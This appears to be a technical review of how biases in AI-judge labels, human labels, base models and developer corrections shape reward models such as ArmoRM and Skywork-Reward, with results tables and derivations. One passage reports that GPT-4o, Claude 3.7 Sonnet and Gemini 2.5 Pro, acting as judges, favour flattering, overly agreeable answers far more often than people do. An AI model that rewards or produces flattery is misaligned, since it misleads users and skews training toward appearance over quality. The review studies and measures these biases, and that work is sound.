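"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in some of the literature. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer a response and the probability that an AI judge does. By that definition, a teacher that picks the better answer 75% of the time is biased if people pick it 90% of the time. The student still ranks the two answers correctly, because the ranking reverses only if the teacher picks the worse answer more than half the time. But the gap between the student's scores is too small, which matters when developers use the scores themselves in reinforcement learning.

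### What the averaging argument assumes

The student has to learn what similar pairs have in common rather than memorize each label. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) describes students that overfit to their teacher's mistakes and generalize worse. In an image-classification example, filtering out the teacher's wrong labels helped the student considerably. Similar pairs also have to be separate pieces of evidence, and UltraFeedback's pairs from a single prompt are not.

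GPT-4's errors must also be unrelated to anything the reward model can detect, or they won't average out in training. Having GPT-4 judge the same pair again doesn't test this. It might make the same mistake every time because of some quirk of that pair, and such quirks would still average out across thousands of pairs. A mild preference for longer responses can make its judgments of any one pair look inconsistent, but the bias will not average out.

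A reward model's design affects which of its labeler's biases it can detect. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of their AI labelers, chose the response in the same position in 56% of pairs even after they swapped the order, and that position was nearly always the second. This is a strong systematic bias, but a reward model scores each response separately without seeing its position, so if the order is random, the bias acts as noise in its training data. Lee and colleagues also averaged the labeler's answers over both orders, which would have removed much of the bias before training.

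Lastly, the teacher must be right more often than wrong on every kind of pair that the student can tell apart. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. *CleanRM* points out that classical methods for handling noisy labels generally assume a uniform error rate, but in preference data the rate varies from pair to pair. A teacher that is right on 75% of all pairs could be right on 85% of factual questions and 40% of requests for emotional support. The student would then be more accurate than the teacher on the factual questions but less accurate on the requests for support.

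Students have outperformed their teachers in some experiments, though not with preference labels. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), students trained on labels from other language models could produce better labels than those they learned from. The effect was more noticeable when there were many more noisy labels than real labels used for the teacher. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) deliberately corrupted the training labels and found that the student's lead over its teacher grew with the amount of corruption.

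The evidence for preference labels is thinner. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, and a reward model trained on its labels agreed with people on 66.4%. When the much larger PaLM 2 L was the labeler, it agreed with people more often than the reward model did, at 78.0% against 74.2%. Lee and colleagues measured the labelers on pairs where the annotators had been confident and the reward models on a separate held-out set, so neither comparison is exact. Still, the pattern fits the averaging argument, since a weak labeler leaves more random error to remove.

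### Where ArmoRM's lead came from

Averaging probably doesn't explain most of ArmoRM's lead on RewardBench. Its backbone is already a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on a mixture in which models judged about two-thirds of the pairs. That backbone scored 83.6, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo, and ArmoRM's later stages added 5.4 points.

About half of the final lead over GPT-4 Turbo comes from the reasoning category, where the backbone roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo and the finished ArmoRM beat it by more than ten points. The later stages left the backbone unchanged, so the gain must have come from using its internal representation differently, through the 19 ratings, the weights on them and the correction for verbosity. These stages also used some new data, including 80,000 pairs, probably labeled by people, from a dataset of checked reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues did not test each change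 separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge, so a benchmark score for one method may not apply to another. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on 1,000 pairs for each of three tasks. When GPT-4 rated responses one at a time, it agreed with people on 76% of the summary pairs, 74% of the helpfulness pairs and 79% of the harmlessness pairs. When it chose between two responses directly, the figures were 73%, 74% and 56%.

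On other tests the lead mostly disappears. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared many reward models and AI judges on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench v2 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.6 | 67.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 73.8 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 59.8 |
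| **Average** | **67.4** | **70.4** |

GPT-4o is clearly ahead on four of the seven, including PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences. ArmoRM therefore outscored GPT-4 judges only on some kinds of pair. It may have averaged away some of GPT-4's errors, or it may have learned some things from people and others from GPT-4. The benchmark scores fit both explanations equally well.

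### The same pairs, labeled twice

The closest evidence on influence comes from experiments in which people and an AI judge label the same pairs, and models are then trained on each set of labels. None of these experiments covers ArmoRM.

For each of three tasks, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and one on labels from an AI judge, PaLM 2 L, then used each reward model to train a policy. The accuracy columns show how often each reward model agreed with held-out human labels. For summaries and helpfulness, the policy columns show how often people preferred the trained policy to the one it started from. For harmlessness, the policy columns show the share of responses that people rated harmless.

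| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, but the policies trained with them were no better on the first two tasks and worse on the third. Part of the accuracy gap exists because the test labels came from the same kind of annotators as the human training labels. Higher accuracy also didn't lead to a better policy when two prompts for the AI labeler were compared on summaries. The simpler prompt produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained with the other prompt's reward model. Training on human and AI labels together brought no improvement over human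 labels alone.

An earlier experiment, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), did use GPT-4. A small LLaMA model generated pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions. Paid crowdworkers labeled the pairs, and so did GPT-4 and a group of 13 simulated annotators built from several OpenAI models and prompts. The researchers flipped a quarter of the simulated group's labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They trained a policy on each of the three sets of labels, and people compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

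The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on the flipped labels won 43%. The starting model won 44%. The human and GPT-4 labels gave different results even though GPT-4 matched the majority of three annotators about as often as another annotator did (65% against 66%). However, the five-point gap is only about twice the standard error. The crowdworkers who judged the final policies also came from the pool that had labeled the training data, which would favor the policy trained on their preferences.

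Random label flips favor neither response, so they should cancel out with enough pairs, but this can take much more data. If a judge is right 75% of the time, flipping a quarter of its labels lowers that to 62.5%, and a student then needs roughly five times as many similar pairs to find the correct majority with the same confidence. In the flipped-label experiment, which used 10,000 pairs, the policy ended up no better than before training. The flips may not explain the whole drop, since this set also came from different annotators.

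AI labels sometimes give better training results than human ones. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) relabeled 5,200 human-judged pairs with an automatic score, which agreed with the human choice on about 68% of them. On the pairs where the two disagreed, training on the automatic labels gave better results than training on the human ones. At least some of the evaluation used MT-Bench, on which a language model usually grades the answers, and such a grader may favor the same kinds of answers as the automatic score.

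The most recent of these comparisons tests the reward models themselves. Liu and colleagues started from the Skywork-Reward dataset, added pairs from a common pool, and varied who filtered the additions. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. When the language models were shown similar pairs that people had already labeled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with language models alone.

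The team also varied how the human annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference the team accepted between its test subsets. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had a language model's notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain. It reached 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let annotators use search engines, run code and consult leading chat models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The dataset lists these as human labels, but language models helped people arrive at them.

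## Which biases come from the GPT-4 labels and which from elsewhere

The sources of bias in a reward model include GPT-4's labels, human annotators' choices, the base model, and developers' adjustments to scores. To attribute a bias to GPT-4's labels, researchers would need to show that GPT-4 has the bias, that the pairs it labeled contain it, and that a comparable reward model trained on another judge's labels lacks it. Most studies cover only one or two of these points.

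### Length

Dong and colleagues measured length bias in two reward models. They sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts from one policy, then computed the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, which was trained on UltraFeedback and three human-judged datasets. It was 0.06 for their own Llama 3 8B model, which was trained on the larger mixture later used to train ArmoRM's backbone.

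Both correlations are weak. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the longer of two responses would get the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is about 56% for UltraRM-13B and 52% for the other model. Some of this preference may also be deserved, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete.

The comparison can't show that GPT-4's labels caused the gap, because the two models also differ in base model, size and most of their training data. Both were trained on UltraFeedback. Dong and colleagues suspect that three of the added datasets, Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract, helped reduce the length bias. In all three, the preferred responses are shorter than the rejected ones. GPT-4 judged the Capybara and OpenOrca pairs, but in UltraInteract the preferred response is the correct solution. If Dong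 and colleagues are right, GPT-4's labels for Capybara and OpenOrca helped reduce the bias.

Reward models can also learn to favor length from human labels. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and found a strong correlation between score and length.

To see whether preference data causes length bias in reward models, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured how often the longer response in a pair is the preferred one. A rate above 50% lets a reward model do better than chance by learning length alone. Balancing the data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation between score and length on one dataset, STACK, and the reward model still picked the preferred response more often than chance. On another, RLCD, the length bias remained, so an excess of longer winners can't have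 been its only cause. The base model may have already favored longer text, or the labels may have favored something that usually comes with length, such as detail.

*RRM* (2024) also found that chosen responses were longer on average in reward-model training data. It introduced a training method that evened out the lengths, leaving chosen responses in the resulting data slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

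Newer reward models still show the correlation. On RewardBench v2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a rank correlation between score and length of 0.27 for an 8B Llama reward model from Skywork and 0.37 for a similar model from AllenAI. The paper describes these models as trained to have no length bias. The Skywork model is probably from the V2 series, because the paper also covers Skywork models built from Qwen, which were not part of the first Skywork-Reward release. These figures come from benchmark responses, not repeated samples of one policy, so they can't be compared directly with Dong and colleagues' 0.19 and 0.06.

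### ArmoRM's verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. The gating network can't cancel this out, because its weights are never negative. They therefore correct each rating before the network combines them:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is ArmoRM's predicted verbosity rating, which it learned from HelpSteer's human annotators. The developers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating has a Spearman correlation of zero with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ across UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of raw values, so there is no simple formula for $\lambda_i$. With the more familiar Pearson correlation, it would be

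$$\lambda_i = \rho_i\, \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{verbose}}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation before correction and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. If a helpfulness rating has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10, $\lambda_i$ is 0.9. A response rated 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity then drops to 0.17. A tighter response rated 0.74 and 0.55 drops to about 0.25, so it now ranks first.

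The correction applies whatever the cause of the correlation, so it lowers the ratings of answers that needed the extra length as well as padded ones. It removes only what the verbosity rating captures, so bold type, headings and technical vocabulary can still raise a score if human annotators didn't treat them as verbose.

A zero correlation across the whole dataset can also hide a length bias within individual prompts. For ordinary covariance, the total splits into two parts:

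$$\mathrm{Cov}(r', v) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r', v \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r' \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[v \mid x]\big)$$

where $v$ is verbosity and $x$ the prompt. The first part measures whether more verbose answers to the same prompt score higher, and it is the one that matters when ArmoRM ranks responses. The second compares different prompts. If difficult prompts draw long answers with low ratings, the second part is negative and can cancel a positive first part. Spearman correlation doesn't split so neatly, but the same problem can arise.

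The final score could favor verbosity even if none of the corrected ratings correlated with it, because the gating network sets the weights for each prompt and could give a rating more weight on prompts where that rating still rises with length. The correction was also fitted to UltraFeedback's responses, which came from models available in 2023, so it might be too strong or too weak for the newer Llama responses that ArmoRM scored for Magpie. Wang and colleagues evaluated the finished model only on RewardBench accuracy, which doesn't measure how much length bias remained.

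The coefficients could help distinguish GPT-4's verbosity bias from people's. If GPT-4's ratings depended more on verbosity than people's did, ArmoRM's GPT-4-trained helpfulness rating should correlate more strongly with verbosity before correction than its human-trained one. The paper doesn't list these correlations, but anyone could compute them by running the released model on UltraFeedback. The comparison would be imperfect because the two ratings share a backbone.

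### Formatting and GPT-4's own style

The evidence that GPT-4 passed on a bias is stronger for formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested GPT-4 and several open preference models on response pairs designed to reveal format biases. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted response about half the time, but GPT-4 strongly favored every pattern tested. The preference datasets annotated by GPT-4 also favored formatted responses.

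FsfairX, a Llama 3 8B reward model trained on the data mixture from Dong and colleagues' project, showed a bias for every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks. This matched the statistics of its training data. GPT-4 favors both emojis and exclamation marks, so FsfairX seems to have acquired the biases in its data rather than all of GPT-4's. But the mixture also includes human labels, and nobody trained a second FsfairX on the same pairs labeled by another judge.

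ArmoRM was less biased toward formatting overall but still strongly favored bold text. One would expect this from a correction that subtracts only a verbosity rating. The paper credits the improvement to ArmoRM's separate ratings, several of which have little to do with formatting.

GPT-4 might also favor answers written in its own style. It rated some of its own answers in UltraFeedback, and they appear in roughly 40,000 of the 340,025 pairs. If GPT-4 overrated those answers, ArmoRM would have learned to favor their phrasing and layout. High ratings alone wouldn't show that GPT-4 overrated them, because it was probably among the strongest models in the pool. A proper test would pair GPT-4's answers with answers of similar quality from other models, then compare GPT-4's verdicts with those of people who don't know which model wrote which answer.

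### Structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolates five features of a response, one at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that changes caused by rewriting itself affect both sides.

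They gave the pairs to four reward models trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's dataset, including the Llama and Gemma models in the Skywork-Reward series. They also collected three human judgments per pair. They judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task required expert knowledge.

The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models and people differed more on other features. The last two columns of the table show the results after the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on counterexamples, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

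| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | −10.0 [−20.2, 0.2] | +4.7 [−5.4, 14.9] |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 [−29.7, −0.7] | −3.4 [−17.8, 11.0] |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 [−39.1, −12.5] | −17.0 [−31.1, −2.9] |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 [−43.2, −16.5] | −22.7 [−36.0, −9.4] |
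| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 [−22.8, 6.9] | +3.8 [−11.0, 18.7] |

To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human preferences, but ArmoRM, which learned partly from GPT-4, supplied about 71% of the labels in that version of the dataset. The preference for structure may therefore come largely from ArmoRM. People rated the HelpSteer2 pairs, so splitting the sample by judge would help test this, but the paper pools all the pairs.

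A 65.5% preference in the labels could become much stronger in the model through the averaging described earlier. The base model may also have contributed. People chose the structured rewrites about as often as the reward models did, so this preference would probably have appeared with human labels too.

The training labels explain the length result less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between length and preference in the training sample was close to the correlation in human judgments of the rewritten pairs. People usually preferred the shorter rewrite, while the reward models usually preferred the longer one. If the training labels did not favor length, the reward models must have learned the preference elsewhere, perhaps from the base model or from a feature that often accompanies length. Two of the four models could also have learned it from a separate mixture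 of more than 600,000 pairs, which they trained on before Skywork's data.

The flattery results are the clearest sign that a proprietary judge's bias did not carry over to the reward models. In the same tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, chose the more agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it no more often than people did. GPT-4o is a later model than the GPT-4 that rated UltraFeedback, so the older judge may not have had this bias. Most of Skywork's data also consists of tasks such as math and coding, which offer little opportunity to agree with a user's opinion.

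For the fine-tuning, the researchers took pairs from Skywork's data in which neither response had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with extra examples from real conversations, were enough to change the models noticeably, but their average RewardBench scores barely changed.

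A single round of fine-tuning on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness lowered the rates for those three biases to about 45%, 23% and 39%, respectively. The improvement was clear for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but the drop in disagreement with people was too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the models had been no more biased than people.

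These results show that relatively few examples can weaken a bias, but not where it came from. Counterexamples would weaken a preference whether it came from GPT-4, people or the base model. The evaluation also used only 100 pairs per feature, all from single-turn questions in English.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model begins training with whatever its base model has already learned. Before training their reward model, Dong and colleagues prompted its base model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to judge RewardBench pairs. It picked the better response in 93.6% of the Chat pairs but only 44.3% of the Chat-Hard pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. Prompted judging differs from scoring, so some of the shortfall could come from how the model answered the judging prompt. Still, the result suggests that the base model favored some of the wrong answers before it saw any labels from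 their mixture. After training on those labels, it scored 65.1% on Chat-Hard.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this inheritance by scoring individual words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored "Freedom".

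To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers tested ten leading open reward models, including ArmoRM and three Skywork-Reward models. Six were built from Llama and four from Gemma. The researchers used a dictionary compiled by psychologists that sorts words into agency (individual achievement) and communion (relationships with others). They asked for the best thing in 27 phrasings and the worst thing in another 27.

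Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. Both families placed communion words among their top ten answers, but only the Llama-based models also placed agency words there, an average of 2.33.

The researchers found the same difference in the language models from which developers build these reward models. They compared the probabilities that a Llama model and a Gemma model assign to each possible next word. For each word they computed

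$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the word and $q$ is Llama's. The logarithm is the same log-ratio that stands in for a reward in DPO. The weight in front keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the ranking. If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama 0.6, for example, its score would be about 0.63.

In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way on agency and communion words, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

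Formatting biases may also come from the base model. In the comparison between the smallest Gemma and a small Llama model, the symbol that starts bold text was even more strongly associated with Gemma than "Love" was. This difference nearly vanished with the larger Gemma models, but a base model's formatting tendencies could affect a reward model built from it before any judge has labeled a pair.

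Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data, settings and loss functions. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then leveled off without closing. They also trained on subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the pairs made little difference, but the gap narrowed substantially only with about 100,000 pairs or more.

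More data doesn't always close the gap between reward models. A reward model built from Qwen leaned further toward communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. Reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its preferences.

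The experiment gives strong evidence that the base model matters, since nothing else differed between the Llama and Gemma runs, but it doesn't compare GPT-4 labels with human labels. Most of Skywork's labels came from ArmoRM, and some came directly from GPT-4. Christian and colleagues don't say who judged Unified Feedback, which may also contain GPT-4 labels. Training Llama and Gemma reward models on the same pairs, once with GPT-4's labels and once with people's, would show whether the base model or the judge has more influence on the scores for those questions.

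Skywork-Reward trained on about 80,000 pairs, too few to narrow the gap, and its two models used different base models. ArmoRM's backbone trained on several hundred thousand pairs, which probably weakened the base model's influence but may not have removed it. The tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much these preferences affect scores for ordinary paragraphs.

### Corrections made by hand

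Developers' attempts to remove biases can add new ones. One example is the offsets that Skywork's team subtracted from ArmoRM's scores because Llama 3 8B's responses had scored so highly. The two responses in a Magpie pair always come from the same model, so subtracting a constant from both left every label unchanged. The offsets affected only which pairs the team kept:

| Magpie set | Pairs before selection | Pairs kept | Share kept |
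|---|---|---|---|
| Air (Llama 3 8B) | About 98,000 | 42 | 0.04% |
| Pro (Llama 3 70B) | About 98,000 | 2,030 | 2% |
| Pro (Llama 3.1 70B) | About 98,000 | 29,682 | 30% |
| Ultra (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 50,000 | 27,785 | 56% |

About 97% of the remaining Magpie pairs therefore come from the two Llama 3.1 models, which means Skywork-Reward saw few ArmoRM-labeled comparisons between weaker answers. The imbalance doesn't teach it to prefer a large model's answer over a small model's, since no Magpie pair compares the two. Liu and colleagues said the adjustment worked well in practice but did not report the reward models' scores without it.

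Nobody has established why ArmoRM scored the 8B model's answers so highly, but several possible explanations don't require a bias in GPT-4's labels. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models' responses were unlike those in ArmoRM's training data. ArmoRM's backbone also started out as Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that wrote those answers, and Christian and colleagues' results make it plausible that some of the base model's preferences survived. The verbosity correction could have lowered the scores of larger models if they wrote longer answers. The 8B model also wrote its own prompts, which may have been easier.

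OffsetBias, the GPT-4-labeled part of Skywork's data, is another attempted correction, meant to make reward models rely less on appearance. *From Lists to Emojis* compared FsfairX before and after fine-tuning on this kind of data. The fine-tuned model still favored bold text, and it favored lists more strongly than before. The dataset may help with the problems it was designed for while making another bias worse.

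Dong and colleagues used a simpler length correction when selecting responses for training, subtracting 0.001 points from a response's score for every character. An answer that is 500 characters longer loses another half a point, whether the extra text is padding or a necessary explanation. More sophisticated corrections can also fail. *One Bias After Another* used a probe, a small model that reads a reward model's internal representation, to estimate and remove the effect of length, but on RewardBench v2 this raised the AllenAI model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

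### Likely sources

The table lists each bias with its most likely source. Only the difference between Llama and Gemma comes from an experiment that held the training data fixed and changed the suspected cause.

| Bias | Likely source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for longer responses | Human and GPT-4 labels, possibly also the base model | Strong that GPT-4 labels aren't necessary; weak on how much they add |
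| Higher scores for bold text and lists | GPT-4 labels, with some contribution from human preferences | Moderate: GPT-4, its labeled data and a reward model share the bias, but no one has swapped the judge |
| Preference for structure in models trained on Skywork's data | ArmoRM's labels, with some contribution from human preferences | Moderate for the labels; weak for GPT-4's share |
| Higher scores for jargon and vagueness | Unclear; the labels lean slightly toward jargon | Strong that the bias exists; weak on its source |
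| Flattery | Not clearly inherited from AI judges; reward models favor it no more than people do | Moderate, from 100 pairs |
| Higher scores for GPT-4's own style | GPT-4 labels, if the bias exists | No direct test |
| "Freedom" rather than "Love" | Base model | Strong for one-word answers from Llama and Gemma |
| High ArmoRM scores for Llama 3 8B's answers | Unknown; possibly the base model, the verbosity correction or easier prompts | Weak: one team's observation |
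| Few training pairs from smaller and older Llama models | Skywork's manual offsets, combined with ArmoRM's scores | Strong for the effect on the data; none for the effect on scores |

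## Whether on-policy relabeling only passes on the teacher's preferences

A short argument leads to the conclusion that a policy trained on its own relabeled responses learns nothing except GPT-4's preferences:

1. The reward model is a fixed function, so it always gives the same score to the same prompt and response.
2. Its developers finished training it before the policy wrote the new responses.
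3. Its labels for those responses therefore contain no information about anyone's preferences that the reward model didn't already hold.
4. The preferences it held came from GPT-4.
5. So the policy learns only GPT-4's preferences.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct for any reward model that stays frozen during relabeling. Step 4 is at most partly true of ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, so the word "only" in step 5 is wrong. The conclusion also leaves out that relabeling adds the policy's own responses to the training data and makes the reward model score text that nobody has judged.

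### What a frozen reward model's labels can contain

ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward fit steps 1 and 2. Projects download the released weights and leave them unchanged, and in the loop that Dong and colleagues describe, one reward model labels all three rounds. For early Claude models and Llama 2, Anthropic and Meta instead collected new human preferences on responses from updated policies. Those labels were new evidence about what people prefer, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

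Step 3 follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let $T$ stand for the teacher's preferences, $R$ for a reward model trained on some of the teacher's judgments, and $L$ for the labels that the reward model gives to new responses. If the teacher affects the labels only through the reward model, then

$$I(T; L) \le I(T; R)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. In plain words, nobody can learn more about an original by making further copies of a copy.

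Suppose GPT-4 favors either bulleted answers or plain paragraphs, and the two seem equally likely before testing. Learning which one it favors would provide one bit of information. If the reward model has a 90% chance of having learned the right preference, inspecting it provides 0.53 bits about GPT-4. Having the reward model label a million new pairs provides no more than that, because every label repeats what it had already learned. Asking GPT-4 itself about one new pair would provide the full bit, if GPT-4 always follows its preference.

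Skywork-Reward is further from GPT-4, since ArmoRM labeled most of its pairs. If each step copies the preference with 90% reliability, the information about GPT-4's preference falls from 0.53 bits in ArmoRM to 0.32 in a reward model trained on ArmoRM's labels, and to 0.20 in a policy trained on that reward model's labels. GPT-4 labeled some of Skywork-Reward's pairs directly, which would recover some of the lost information. But losing information about GPT-4 doesn't make the final preference weaker. The policy could use bullets in almost every answer, and that would still be weak evidence of whether GPT-4 likes them.

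The inequality limits what the labels reveal about the teacher, but not how much the policy improves. The policy starts without most of the preferences the reward model has learned, and each labeled pair transfers a little more of them. Dong and colleagues cite earlier projects that trained a reward model on a static dataset and then used it to label new responses. The resulting policies outperformed policies trained on the static dataset alone, without new judgments from a person or a teacher.

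Choosing among many responses also transfers more information per prompt than labeling an existing pair. A pair's label conveys at most one bit about the reward model's ranking. Picking the best and worst of 16 responses has 240 possible outcomes and can convey up to 7.9 bits.

Developers can add their own preferences at this stage. Dong and colleagues subtracted points for every character in a response, so the labels reflected their view of how long an answer should be, which came from neither GPT-4 nor the reward model.

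### Where the reward model's preferences came from

Step 4 is the weak point in the argument. People judged a substantial part of ArmoRM's training data, and the base model and the developers' corrections also affected both reward models. A policy trained on ArmoRM's labels therefore learns a mixture of preferences.

GPT-4 can also influence the policy other than through the reward model. Dong and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate answers from collections such as ShareGPT and SlimOrca, which contain text written by GPT models. The policy therefore probably had some of GPT-4's style before relabeling began, and would have had it even if people had judged every pair.

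### What the policy's own responses add

In on-policy relabeling, the policy writes both responses in each pair. Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of math problem 25% of the time. The probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or about 99%. If the reward model can recognize a correct solution, the response it chooses from the policy's own attempts will nearly always be correct, and training makes the policy produce such solutions more often.

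To measure this effect, researchers have to change who wrote the responses while keeping the same judge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, did so with PairRM, a small open model that ranks responses. They replaced GPT-4's labels on the UltraFeedback responses with PairRM's. They also had each policy answer the same prompts and PairRM label those answers. They then trained each policy with two rounds of DPO, using every combination of the two kinds of response.

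The table shows length-controlled win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Length control adjusts for the tendency of longer answers to win. "UF" stands for UltraFeedback's responses and "own" for the policy's.

| Starting model | Before | UF | Own | UF, then UF | UF, then own | Own, then UF | Own, then own |
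|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B (before DPO) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

PairRM supplied every label, so the differences within a row come from the responses. In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's as from its own. After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses raised its score by 12.5 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback raised it by 3.0. The three weakest models did better with UltraFeedback's responses in every comparison, but many of those gaps are no larger than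 the benchmark's standard error of about one point.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by the quality of the policy's own answers. A weak policy's samples include few good responses, so picking the best one teaches it little, and it benefits more from varied answers by other models. PairRM preferred Llama 3's own responses to UltraFeedback's in 62% of comparisons, but Phi-2's in only 23%. (The formula in the paper defines this percentage the other way round, but only this reading fits the conclusions that the researchers draw from it.)

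They also tested whether it matters that the policy wrote the better responses. They had Llama 3 answer the prompts, had PairRM label the answers, and used the pairs to train a Zephyr policy that had already completed a round on UltraFeedback. It gained 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback responses and 12.5 from its own responses. So part of the benefit of on-policy responses may come from better text, whichever model writes it.

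*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found a much smaller benefit when it used the Gemma-based Skywork-Reward model to label both UltraFeedback's responses and the policy's own. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with the policy's own responses and 27.9 with UltraFeedback's. Starting from a Llama 3.1 model trained only to imitate example answers, it scored 15.2 and 14.2. An equal mix of the two kinds of pair, with the same total number of pairs, scored higher than either alone, at 29.4 for the Instruct model and 20.6 for the other.

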